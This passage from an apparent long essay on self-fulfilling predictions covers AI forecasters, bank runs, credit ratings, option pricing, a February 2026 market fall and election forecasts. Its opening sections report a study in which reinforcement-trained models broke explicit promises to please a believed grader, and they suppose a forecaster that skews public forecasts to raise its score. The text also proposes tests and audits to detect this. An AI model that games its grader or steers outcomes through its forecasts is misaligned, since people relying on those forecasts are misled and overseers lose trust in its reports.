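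This reply is right about what training rewards, but it doesn't show how the finished model will behave in a situation it never met in training. Rubi and Johannes make this point about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. On historical data, a model that reports its beliefs, one that maximizes its expected score and one that predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer will all give the same answers, so training on that data can't favor one over the others. Their answers differ only once people start to read the forecasts.

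In Rubi and Johannes's example, an event has two fixed points, at 80% and 30%. Under the quadratic score, a correct 80% earns 0.68 on average and a correct 30% earns 0.58, so a model that maximizes its score would give 80%. A model that reports its beliefs could give either, and something other than the score determines which, perhaps the order in which it evaluated them.

They think there is some reason to expect the honest kind of model. Both kinds must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizer must also calculate what to report, which doesn't improve its score on historical data. If that calculation led it to misstate a forecast during training, its score would fall. But this puts only weak pressure on a model to avoid small misstatements, and none on a model that misstates its forecasts only when it predicts that people will read them.

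The simplicity argument is also weaker for a forecaster built on a general language model, because other training may already have taught the model to work out what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found evidence of this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The study used coding tasks and tests of honesty, not forecasting.

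They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task even at the expense of honesty. The other copy's documents implied that it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. With a version from early in the run, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a version from late in the run, the first broke it 87% of the time and the second 9%. The gap due to beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

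A forecaster with this tendency might steer outcomes the first time its forecasts became public, even if it had been trained only on resolved questions. It would need to believe that something was scoring its published forecasts, and to understand how readers would respond. Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking depends on context, so a model that seeks reward on coding tasks may not do so when forecasting. Their result makes the fourth premise more plausible for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but the evidence is indirect.

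### Tests for seeking

A tester can ask for some forecasts that people will read and others that stay sealed until the outcome is known, and tell the system which is which. Suppose the concert with a 70% fixed point and a response slope of 0.25 also has a baseline of 70%. An honest system gives 70% in both cases. A system that maximizes its score gives 70% when the forecast is sealed and 80% when it is public. With a public forecast of 80%, 72.5% of such concerts sell out, so only its public forecasts are overconfident, by 7.5 points. About 140 public forecasts would be enough to show an error of that size fairly clearly.

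A difference between the sealed and public forecasts doesn't by itself show that a system seeks self-fulfilling predictions. An honest forecaster also changes its answer when publication changes the outcome, so the tester has to compare the public forecasts with what happened. That comparison still misses a system that chooses among exact fixed points, because its forecasts are never wrong. Sealed forecasts can also leak. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who want an answer will rephrase the question and ask again, and that a rival forecaster may publish a similar figure.

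A more detailed test varies the number of readers to see whether the exaggeration grows with the audience. If half the audience sees the concert forecast and the slope falls to 0.125, the best-scoring forecast falls from 80% to about 73%, while the honest one stays at 70%. Exaggeration that follows this pattern is hard to explain as ordinary overconfidence. The test works only if the system has accurate information about the size of its audience and the forecast doesn't reach everyone else through the press. Measuring how far the outcomes themselves move is a separate task, because a forecast can have a large influence that nobody sought.

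Where several forecasts are self-consistent, a tester can look for a preference for the most certain one. A good test case has two stable fixed points, say 40% and 90%, and starts the system close to 40%. A system that only corrects its errors will settle at 40%, while one that seeks a high score may jump to 90%, where it can expect to score better. The tester would need many such cases, with the more certain answer sometimes high and sometimes low, to rule out a bias toward high numbers. The bank-run function would be a poor test because its uncertain fixed point at 60% is unstable, so plain retraining avoids it just as a score-maximizer does. Even a good test could miss a forecaster that sought some other result, such as its owner's profit.

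Højmark and colleagues' method suggests a test that varies what the forecaster believes about its grader. This can't change the honest answer, whereas varying the forecast's influence, as the other tests do, can. A tester could train one copy of a system to believe that its scoring rule puts the largest stakes on high forecasts, and another to believe that it puts them on low ones. An honest forecaster would give the same answer for the bank under both. A score-seeking one would favour 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. The tester would need permission to retrain the model, and the extra training might alter its behaviour in other ways. Højmark and colleagues teach the belief through training partly because they found that models sometimes recognise tests about graders and answer accordingly when the grader's preference is in the prompt.

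Auditors can look for the cause directly by examining the training loop. For every step that updated, ranked or discarded a model, they ask whether anyone outside had seen the forecasts before the outcomes occurred, and whether the competing models faced the same outcomes. An audit can expose a risky comparison before it does any harm, and it works even when behaviour provides no evidence, as when a system selects among exact fixed points. But it depends on complete records, and the training logs may not show that a manager kept the version that "did best last quarter". The audit also can't rule out a tendency that the model acquired from other training, or one that appears only after release.

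No single test is enough, because behavioural tests can find a system seeking self-fulfilling predictions that no one rewarded it for seeking, and an audit can find a reward for seeking them that the system has not yet learned to exploit.

The experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Højmark and colleagues come closest to these tests, but neither examined a deployed forecaster. The first used small simulated learners, and the second used general language models on other tasks. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) still lists methods for handling feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes as future work, which suggests that developers have no standard test.

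## Bank runs and financial markets

Economists have long studied how public statements affect banks and markets. People in finance act on their beliefs within hours and leave records of what they did. Most of the evidence concerns human commentators, rating agencies and pricing formulas.

### Why a sound bank can fail

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig (1983), gives the standard model of a bank run. In the model, a bank lets customers withdraw at any time but invests their money in long projects that pay poorly if stopped early. The bank pays customers in the order they arrive until the money runs out.

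Suppose 100 people each deposit $1,000 in a bank. The bank invests the money in a project that turns every $1,000 into $2,000 after two years, but returns only the original $1,000 if the bank stops it after one. The bank promises $1,200 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and divides whatever the project returns after two years among those who wait. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after one year. The other 75 are patient, and each must decide whether to wait.

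| Withdrawals after one year | Each person who withdraws gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1,200 | $1,867 |
| 50 | $1,200 | $1,600 |
| 66 | $1,200 | $1,224 |
| 67 | $1,200 | $1,188 |
| 75 | $1,200 | $800 |
| 99 | $1,200 for the first 83, $400 for the next, nothing for the rest | nothing |

If only 25 people withdraw, the bank pays out $30,000. The remaining $70,000 doubles to $140,000, which gives the other 75 about $1,867 each. A patient depositor who expects this should wait. But one who expects 67 or more people to withdraw should withdraw too, because waiting would pay less than $1,200.

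The bank therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no depositor could do better by changing only their own decision. Either the 75 patient depositors all wait, or everyone runs. The project is equally good in both cases, but depositors receive $170,000 in total if the patient ones wait and $100,000 if everyone runs.

Diamond and Dybvig noted that any signal everyone can see might determine which equilibrium occurs. Their examples included a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast and even sunspots. Suppose the patient depositors all withdraw whenever the newspaper's forecast of a run is 50% or more, and otherwise wait. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are then always correct. Each depositor has good reason to keep following the newspaper as long as the others do, even if its forecasts contain no information about the bank. The bank-run function describes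 readers who respond more gradually.

Nobody in Diamond and Dybvig's model wants a bank run, so a newspaper that honestly forecast a 100% chance of a run would cause one incidentally. Their remedy was deposit insurance. If the government guarantees every deposit, patient depositors can safely wait, whatever they expect others to do. The forecast then has no effect, so the response slope is zero.

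The two equilibria depend on depositors all having the same information. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, instead gave each depositor a slightly different private estimate of the bank's prospects, an approach called a global game. They assumed that a depositor with a low enough estimate withdraws and one with a high enough estimate waits, whatever the others do. A depositor whose estimate is just above the low level knows that many others probably have lower estimates and will withdraw, so she withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to a depositor with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. Similar reasoning works downwards from the high level, and the two meet at a single cut-off. A depositor at the cut-off can't tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so she treats every number of withdrawals from 25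 to 100 as equally likely. In the example above, waiting would then pay about $1,064 on average and withdrawing about $1,176, so the depositors would run. The project would have to return about $2,210 instead of $2,000 to prevent this.

Depositors in this version still run because of what they expect each other to do, but an uninformative signal can't start or stop the run. Christian Hellwig showed in 2002 that multiple equilibria become possible again when public information is precise enough relative to private information. A forecast that everyone reads, and knows that everyone else reads, can therefore have more influence than its information alone would justify.

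### Public warnings and real runs

Real runs usually start at troubled banks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a warning. IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, failed in July 2008 after Senator Charles Schumer released a letter in which he questioned whether it would survive. Depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion in the 11 business days after the letter's release, and the bank's regulator blamed the letter for the failure. Schumer blamed the regulator, and the US Treasury's inspector general later attributed the failure mainly to the bank's risky lending. Schumer had urged regulators in the letter to prevent a collapse, so any part it played in causing one appears to have been incidental.

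A 2001 bank run in India is evidence that expectations alone can cause a run. *Understanding Bank Runs* (Iyer and Puri, 2012) studied a solvent cooperative bank whose customers rushed to withdraw after a nearby bank failed. Depositors were more likely to run if people in their social network had already done so. Those with deposits above the insurance limit were the most likely to run.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. Two days earlier, it had announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Many belonged to technology start-ups whose founders knew each other and used Twitter.

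Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) tested in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* whether Twitter made the run and its spread to other banks worse. They collected about 5.4 million tweets about US banks from January 2020 to 13 March 2023, and measured how much people had discussed each bank before the run, which helps avoid mistaking tweets about a bank's collapse for a cause of it. They measured the run's severity by the fall in each bank's share price, because frequent data on withdrawals were not readily available.

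Banks with high earlier exposure to Twitter lost 4.3 percentage points more of their market value during the run, according to the study's August 2025 revision. The difference was 6.6 points in a June 2023 draft. Twitter exposure also made the usual risk factors, such as uninsured deposits and losses on assets, stronger predictors of how severe the run was and how much depositors withdrew that quarter.

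The order of the tweets suggests how the run spread. Cookson and colleagues found that tweets with the bank's stock-market symbol, which investors tend to use, increased first. Later that day, general tweets about the bank surged, many of them from people in the start-up community. From 8 to 13 March, users posted 6,528 tweets about the bank that contained words associated with runs, such as "withdraw". That was about five times as many as for First Republic, the next most discussed bank, which failed on 1 May.

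In hourly data from the run, heavy Twitter attention over the previous four hours predicted further falls in bank shares, especially at banks with high run risk. In a draft of their study, Cookson and colleagues also found that more negative tweets went with larger losses. In the revised version, however, they conclude that attention amplified run risk, particularly when messages were widely retweeted, but negative sentiment did not. This fits Diamond and Dybvig's model, in which a run can start simply because depositors believe that others will withdraw.

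The comparison is observational. Customers of a bank with many tweets may also talk to each other in private messages, and they might have run just as fast without Twitter. Share prices can also fall because investors fear something other than withdrawals. The results support the idea that Twitter made weak banks more fragile, but they can't show whether Silicon Valley Bank would have survived without it.

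Most of the depositors who posted about withdrawing had no obvious reason to want the bank to fail. They could protect their own money and warn their friends, and the damage to the bank was a side effect. An investor who had bet against the bank would have had a reason to seek a run, but the run can be explained without such an investor.

### Reflexivity

Investors' beliefs can also change a company's prospects over months or years. The investor George Soros called this reflexivity in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). He argued that people form their views by looking at the situation, which he called the cognitive function, and at the same time change the situation by acting on those views, which he called the participating function. A share price therefore can't simply reflect a company's value, because the price may alter that value.

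One of Soros's examples is the 1960s boom in American conglomerates, companies that grew by buying unrelated businesses. Suppose a conglomerate earns $100 a year and has 100 shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors expect rapid growth and pay $20 for each share. The conglomerate then buys another company that also earns $100 a year but that investors value at only $1,000, and pays with 50 new shares. The combined company earns $200 on 150 shares, or about $1.33 per share. Earnings per share have grown by a third, as investors expected, although neither business has improved. If investors had priced the conglomerate at only $10 a share, it would have needed 100 new shares to buy the company, and earnings per share would have stayed at $1.

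Investors' forecast that the conglomerate would grow helped it to grow. Investors who bought shares because they believed the forecast helped to fulfil it incidentally, while managers who used the high share price to make acquisitions sought to fulfil it. Soros thought that such processes reinforce themselves for a time and then reverse. The conglomerate has to acquire ever larger companies to keep growing at the same rate, and if investors lose confidence, its share price falls and it can no longer buy much with its shares.

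Reflexivity is hard to test as a general theory because it is consistent with both a continuing boom and a sudden collapse. A convincing case needs evidence of the specific way the forecast affected the outcome.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to default, and it can affect the interest the borrower pays. Some loan contracts raise the interest rate automatically after a downgrade. In *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings*, Gustavo Manso (2013) modelled an agency that tries to rate borrowers accurately when its ratings affect the interest they pay.

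Suppose a company owes $100 million and defaults if its cash flow for the year can't cover the interest. Its cash flow is equally likely to be anywhere from $4 million to $24 million. With a high rating, it pays 5% interest, or $5 million, and has a 5% chance of default. With a low rating, it pays 12%, or $12 million, and has a 40% chance of default. If a rating agency defines its high rating as a 5% chance of default and its low rating as a 40% chance, whichever rating it publishes will be correct.

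Manso also shows that accurate ratings can turn a small shock to the company's business into a severe downgrade or an immediate default. Suppose the whole range of possible cash flows falls by $500,000. The chance of default at the lower interest rate rises to 7.5%. If the agency can't give a high rating to a company with more than a 5% chance of default, it must downgrade the company. The company's interest then rises, which raises the chance of default to 42.5%.

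The effect is incidental if the agency considers only accuracy and happens to settle on the low rating. Manso argues that agencies should also consider how their ratings affect a borrower's survival. An agency that chose the high rating for this reason would be seeking a self-fulfilling prediction, and the reason would be defensible. An agency might also choose the high rating because the borrower pays for it, and its default record could look equally good under either motive. An agency that cared only about its quadratic score would favour the high rating too, because a correct forecast of 5% scores 0.905 on average and a correct forecast of 40% scores 0.52.

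Manso's paper presents a theoretical model, and the interest rates in this example are invented. How much a real rating changes default risk depends on the borrower's contracts and on whether lenders already knew about the borrower's problems. A downgrade may barely affect a company that has fixed its interest rate for ten years.

### A formula that traders carried onto the floor

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed today. In 1973, Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and an options exchange opened in Chicago. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced what happened next in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), partly through interviews with traders.

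Option prices in the exchange's first months often differed substantially from the formula's. Black began selling printed sheets of theoretical prices, which traders carried onto the trading floor. They bought options selling for less than the price on the sheet and sold those selling for more, which moved market prices towards the theoretical ones. By the late 1970s, the typical gap was only a few per cent. Sellers who rely on automated house-price estimates may similarly move house prices towards those estimates.

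The formula also assumes that people can trade and borrow cheaply, which became more realistic as the market grew. MacKenzie argues that using the formula helped make the market more like the one it describes. Alternatively, the formula may simply have been right, and traders would have found similar prices by experience. Nobody can test what prices would have been in the 1970s without the sheets, but traders used the sheets to decide on trades, and those trades affected prices, so the sheets very likely had some influence.

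Black was selling a service, and the traders were looking for bargains. The traders made money from the gap between market prices and the formula's prices, so they had no reason to want it to close. The convergence of the two sets of prices was therefore mostly incidental.

The match between option prices and the formula also didn't last. Since the crash of October 1987, options that protect against a large fall in share prices have cost more than the original formula implies. MacKenzie thinks use of the theory may have contributed to this change. Many large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a hedging method based on option theory that required them to sell as prices fell. Their selling probably made the crash worse, and because of the crash, traders came to expect larger falls than the formula assumes. MacKenzie calls this "counterperformativity", meaning that using a model makes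 the market less like the model.

### Predictions that wear out

Investors can also destroy a pattern by trying to profit from it. Finance researchers have published many characteristics that predict which shares will earn unusually high returns. R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, checked what later happened to 97 of these characteristics.

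In "Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (2016), McLean and Pontiff compared the returns from each predictor in three periods: the years covered by the original study, the years between then and publication, and the years after publication. Average returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third. With these average declines, a strategy that earned 1% a month in the first period would have earned about 0.74% in the second and 0.42% in the third.

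Readers of the published paper can't have caused the 26% decline in the middle period. McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on how much of the original return was a statistical accident, and attribute the further 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the research. The decline was larger for predictors with higher original returns, which would attract more investors. Returns fell less among shares that were risky or costly to trade, which would make the pattern harder to exploit.

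Neither the researchers nor the investors wanted the returns to shrink, so this is an incidental self-defeating effect. It can begin as a self-fulfilling one. When investors first read that a group of shares will do well, they buy them and push up the price, so existing owners profit. Later buyers pay the higher price and earn less, so the same prediction can look right after a month and wrong after five years.

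### The Citrini essay of February 2026

Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Substack on Sunday 22 February 2026. The firm labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction" and wrote that its sole intent was to model a possibility that others had neglected.

The essay is written as a memo from June 2028. In this scenario, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, and the workers spend less. Companies with weaker sales then cut costs by buying more AI and dismissing more staff. US unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies is 38% below its peak. The companies harmed include the software firm ServiceNow, the delivery service DoorDash, and the payment companies Mastercard and American Express. At the end, Citrini Research reminds readers that it is still February 2026 and these feedback loops have not begun.

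The next day, the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq composite 1.1% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7%, as Choe (2026) reported in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. Several companies named in the essay fell much more. GoLocalProv's *U.S.: Dow Plummets, It May Have Been Caused By One AI Warning*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, lists Visa, Mastercard, DoorDash, ServiceNow and the asset manager Blackstone among those that fell sharply. At one point, American Express was down about 7.6% and Blackstone 7.1%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*.

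Journalists quickly connected the falls with the essay. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion that some listeners took for news. Historians now think newspapers exaggerated the panic over that broadcast, so the comparison is also a reason to check how much the essay contributed to the falls.

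There were other reasons for shares to fall. On Saturday, President Trump had announced that a new tariff on imports would be 15% instead of 10%. Choe attributed the day's losses to tariffs and investors' existing fears about AI, without mentioning Citrini. Anthropic had also released a tool that finds security flaws in software, and shares in the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike fell 9.8%. IBM had its worst day since 2000, but The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just said its tools could handle Cobol, a programming language important to IBM's older business. Asset managers were already under pressure because Blue Owl Capital had restricted withdrawals from one of its funds.

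The timing doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because investors could have read both the tariff news and the essay before the market opened on Monday. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) reports that share-price futures fell overnight, but the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and rose briefly before it dropped. Sosnick, a strategist at Interactive Brokers, wrote that day that the essay was "said to be" the immediate cause, and added that he hadn't been able to read it.

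The pattern of losses is more informative, because tariffs on imported goods don't explain why payment companies fell so much further than the market. Sosnick reported that fears about AI had already hit software firms, insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics companies in turn, and that Visa and Mastercard had now joined them. The essay described how AI shopping agents might avoid card fees. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reported that losses were concentrated in the sectors the essay described, although tariffs also played a part.

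Citrini chose companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so a general increase in fear about AI would have hurt many of them even without the essay. A stronger test would compare them with equally vulnerable companies that the essay did not name. The essay probably contributed to the falls in payment and delivery shares, but how much it contributed to the fall in the whole market is unknown.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the essay. It points out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year before, and that surveys showed no sudden rise in daily use of AI at work. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If companies tried to replace workers much faster, their demand for computing power would raise its price until some workers were cheaper than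 AI. The rebuttal also argues that measured output can't keep growing while total demand collapses, because someone must buy or invest in whatever the economy produces.

Other critics made the same accounting argument, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to workers. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a partial defence based on Britain's early industrial revolution, when output per person rose while wages stagnated. The rebuttal concerns whether the scenario is plausible, but even a badly flawed scenario can move prices if investors believe it or expect others to sell.

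### Did Citrini seek the effect?

James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, took the danger seriously. He had warned in April 2025 that a "sword of Damocles" hung over white-collar workers, according to Lichtenberg's *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (2026). After the essay spread, he reportedly put the scenario's probability at 10–15%, so he thought the collapse possible but unlikely, which is consistent with the essay's label.

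Van Geelen also told Bloomberg that the market's reaction surprised him, and that he wouldn't have made the essay free if he had expected it. Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%* summarises that interview and reports that Citrini had no bets against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. Its model portfolio held shares in companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet, and van Geelen said the portfolio was not designed for a financial crisis. His position therefore differed from that of the newspaper owner who had bet against the bank.

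Most of this evidence comes from van Geelen. Citrini also sells research subscriptions, so it benefits from attention even if it gains nothing from falling prices. But seeking readers doesn't mean it wanted shares to fall. On the available evidence, the essay's effect on prices was incidental.

The fall in share prices in February 2026 was a reaction to the essay's story and not an event in it, so the facts don't support calling the essay a self-fulfilling prediction. In the story, the S&P 500 rises to nearly 8,000 by October 2026 and crashes in November 2027. The real index closed at about 6,838 on the Monday after publication. The story's main predictions concern mass unemployment, falling consumer spending and mortgage trouble by mid-2028, and a one-day fall in share prices fulfils none of them.

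A fall in share prices could still make such an outcome slightly more likely, because people who lose wealth spend less and companies with lower share prices may invest less. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would reduce US economic growth by about 0.5 percentage points (Lichtenberg, 2026, *People are getting fake news on their phones*). If the effect is proportional, a lasting fall of 1% would reduce growth by about 0.05 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the collapse in the essay.

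Beliefs about AI could also affect software companies directly. In the essay, a procurement manager tells a software supplier that he has been discussing a replacement with OpenAI, and gets a 30% discount. A reader who works in the industry commented that such a threat can succeed even when the replacement wouldn't work, as long as the salesperson thinks the customer believes it would. An essay that spread the belief that AI can replace software could therefore reduce software companies' profits without any improvement in AI. The fall in share prices on one Monday isn't evidence that this happened.

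Citrini said it hoped to leave readers better prepared, and it ended the essay by noting that society still has time to act. If governments heeded the warning and prevented the collapse, the essay would resemble the school's early warning about a student who then graduates. Citrini might then have sought a self-defeating effect on the economy while incidentally causing share prices to fall.

### Judging a market prophet

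Van Geelen became widely known for announcing a bet against Silicon Valley Bank in late 2022, a few months before the bank failed. Successes like this give a forecaster's later statements more influence. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, argues that a record of correct predictions can't establish a forecaster's skill if listeners react to the predictions.

His main example is the investor Warren Buffett. Suppose Buffett buys a share at $30 and his purchase raises the price to $33. Others see that he chose this company over many alternatives, conclude that he expects a much larger gain, and buy shares too. The price rises further, which makes Buffett look right before the company has earned anything. If its profits later disappoint, the price falls again. Buffett has no obvious reason to seek this reaction while he is still buying, because it makes the shares more expensive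 for him.

A prophet's influence can also make a sound judgement look wrong. Suppose Buffett avoids private equity, which invests in companies that don't trade on public markets, because he thinks it is overvalued. His followers withdraw their money from private equity firms. With less to invest, the firms buy only the most promising companies, and their average return rises, contrary to Buffett's prediction. Levmore presents this as a theoretical possibility and doubts that anyone could confirm it from data, because too many other things affect private equity. He also expects the effect to fade with repetition as investors learn to anticipate it.

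Levmore's solution is to test forecasters in a "black box", where they record predictions without announcing them, like the sealed forecasts in a test for steering. The forecaster would need to pass many such trials, and the tester would need to know that the forecaster hadn't given different predictions to different audiences. Otherwise, a forecaster could tell half of 3,200 people that a share will rise and the other half that it will fall, then repeat this with whichever half received the correct prediction. After five rounds, 100 people would have seen five correct predictions in a row.

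The black box measures how well a forecaster predicts what happens without publication, which is a different skill from predicting what happens after a forecast is published. A commentator who is excellent at judging companies in private could still publish wrong predictions by misjudging how many people will follow the advice.

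## Election forecasts and prediction markets

An election forecast can change which candidate voters choose and whether they vote at all. Herbert Simon studied the first effect in the 1954 paper in which he proved that a correct public forecast can exist.

### Bandwagon and underdog voters

Simon considered voters who react to polls by switching either to the candidate they expect to win (bandwagon voters) or to the one they expect to lose (underdog voters). A pollster who publishes what people intended before they saw the poll will therefore be slightly wrong, but can allow for the reaction in advance.

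Suppose 52% of voters intend to re-elect a mayor, and another 0.2% join her for every point above 50% that a published poll gives her. If the pollster publishes 52%, she gets 52 + 0.2 × 2 = 52.4%. If the pollster publishes 52.4%, she gets 52.48%. The forecast and the result agree at 52.5%. If voters moved towards the underdog at the same rate instead, a forecast of 52% would give her 51.6%, and the correct forecast would be about 51.7%.

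The mayor wins in both cases. When the reaction is this mild and disappears in a tied race, a correct forecast can widen or narrow her lead but can't reverse it. An incorrect forecast could make her lose. With bandwagon voters, a poll that wrongly put her on 38% would reduce her share to 49.6%, as would a poll that wrongly put her on 62% with underdog voters.

A strong enough bandwagon effect can make either of two forecasts correct, each with a different winner. Suppose 48% of voters firmly support the mayor, 46% firmly support her challenger, and 6% will join whoever the pollster's forecast shows ahead. If the pollster forecasts 54% for the mayor, she wins with 54%, but if the pollster forecasts 48%, she loses with 48%. The 48% forecast is an incidental self-fulfilling prediction if it came from a sampling error, and a sought one if the pollster picked it to defeat her.

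Researchers disagree about whether bandwagon or underdog voters have more influence. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute bandwagon voting to mental shortcuts and underdog voting to concern for fairness, and note that earlier studies differ on the strength of both. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910*, which covers a period when districts voted on different days, suggests that the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters see opinion polls or early results. In a US survey experiment, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often discussed their vote with other people. However, abandoning one's party is easier in a survey than in an election, and bandwagon and underdog voters partly cancel each other out.

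### Staying at home

A fall in turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose the mayor has 5,200 supporters and her challenger has 4,800. If 60% of each group vote, she wins by 3,120 to 2,880. If a confident forecast of her victory cuts turnout to 55% on both sides, she still wins, by 2,860 to 2,640. But if only her supporters become complacent and their turnout drops to 55%, she loses by 2,860 to 2,880, and the forecast is self-defeating. If only the challenger's supporters give up, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

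Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula in which a person votes if P × B + D is greater than C. P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the sense of civic duty, and C is the time, effort and money voting takes. P is tiny in any large election, but people may think it is larger when the race looks close. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers their estimate of P.

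### Reading a win probability

How settled a race looks depends partly on whether the forecaster publishes the expected vote share or the chance of winning. In July 2026, Tufts Now (2026) described a poll for Maine's Senate seat that put the Democrat ahead by 49% to 46%, while bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave the Democrats a 68% chance of winning. A small lead in votes can mean a large advantage in the chance of winning. If a candidate's expected vote share is 55% and the forecast's typical error (standard deviation) is 4.4 points, the chance of winning is about 87%. Halving the typical error raises the chance to about 99%.

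Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people read the two kinds of numbers. They showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared most of the participant's views. Some participants saw the candidate's expected vote share, some saw the chance of winning, and some saw both. The participants then estimated both quantities. For a candidate on 55% of the vote, with an 87% chance of winning, the average answers were:

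| What participants saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw a win probability expected a landslide. About 9% of those who saw only a win probability estimated a vote share within one point of that probability, which suggests that they confused the two. Across the whole experiment, seeing the probability instead of the vote share also raised people's certainty about who would win by 7 points on a 100-point scale.

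But people who saw the vote share thought the race was much closer to even than it was. They underestimated the candidate's chance of winning by 27 points, compared with 17 points for those who saw the probability. Adding a margin of error to the vote share made no difference. A win probability therefore gives people a worse idea of the margin but a better idea of who will win, and the experiment can't show which matters more when they decide whether to vote.

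### The voting game

Westwood and colleagues studied behaviour by having 1,171 people play five rounds of a game for money. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random in each round. Voting cost $1 and supposedly made the player's team more likely to win. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a vote share and a win probability that supposedly came from a poll of the players, but the software had drawn both at random.

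Players voted less often as the win probability moved away from 50%. A probability 20 points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The effect was about the same for the leading and trailing teams. Westwood and colleagues detected no effect of the vote share on voting.

That contrast is partly because vote shares in the game varied only from 40% to 60%, while win probabilities varied from 1% to 90%. The estimated effect of each point was similar, at 0.13 for vote shares and 0.17 for probabilities, but the estimate for vote shares was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Real vote shares also vary much less than win probabilities, so probabilities could still discourage more people in practice.

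The players weren't calculating their chance of casting the deciding vote. A deciding vote was worth $4, the difference between winning $2 and losing $2, so voting paid only if the chance of casting one was above 25%. Many players voted when their chance was clearly lower. In follow-up experiments, it made no difference whether players thought their group had 32 members or 512. They seem to have used a rough sense of whether their vote could matter, which makes the result somewhat more relevant to large elections.

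The game differs from an election in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. Players had no loyalty to a team they had just joined, no campaign contacted them, and they had little reason to feel a civic duty to vote. In the survey with the invented Senate race, about 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

### Did forecasts matter in 2016?

Before the 2016 US presidential election, well-known forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of beating Donald Trump. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Westwood and colleagues argue that forecasts could have been an important factor if they discouraged Democrats more than Republicans. The game provides no evidence of that difference, because both teams reacted alike to the same forecast. Westwood and colleagues instead cite the mostly left-leaning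 audiences of forecasting websites and a national survey in which more than 30% of Democrats expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit", an unusually high share for a close election.

In the same series of surveys, going back to 1952, people who expected a lopsided result were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to vote. If forecasts caused all of the Democrats' confidence, and that confidence caused the lower turnout, about 0.75% of Democrats stayed at home because of forecasts (30% of 2.5%). With a turnout of 60%, that would have reduced Clinton's vote by about 1.25%. She needed about 0.4% more votes in Michigan, 1.5% more in Pennsylvania and 1.7% more in Wisconsin, and without Florida she had to win all three. By this rough estimate, even with generous assumptions, she would have gained only Michigan without the forecasts. If the effects were as large as those in the game, with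 no matching effect on Republicans, she would have won all three.

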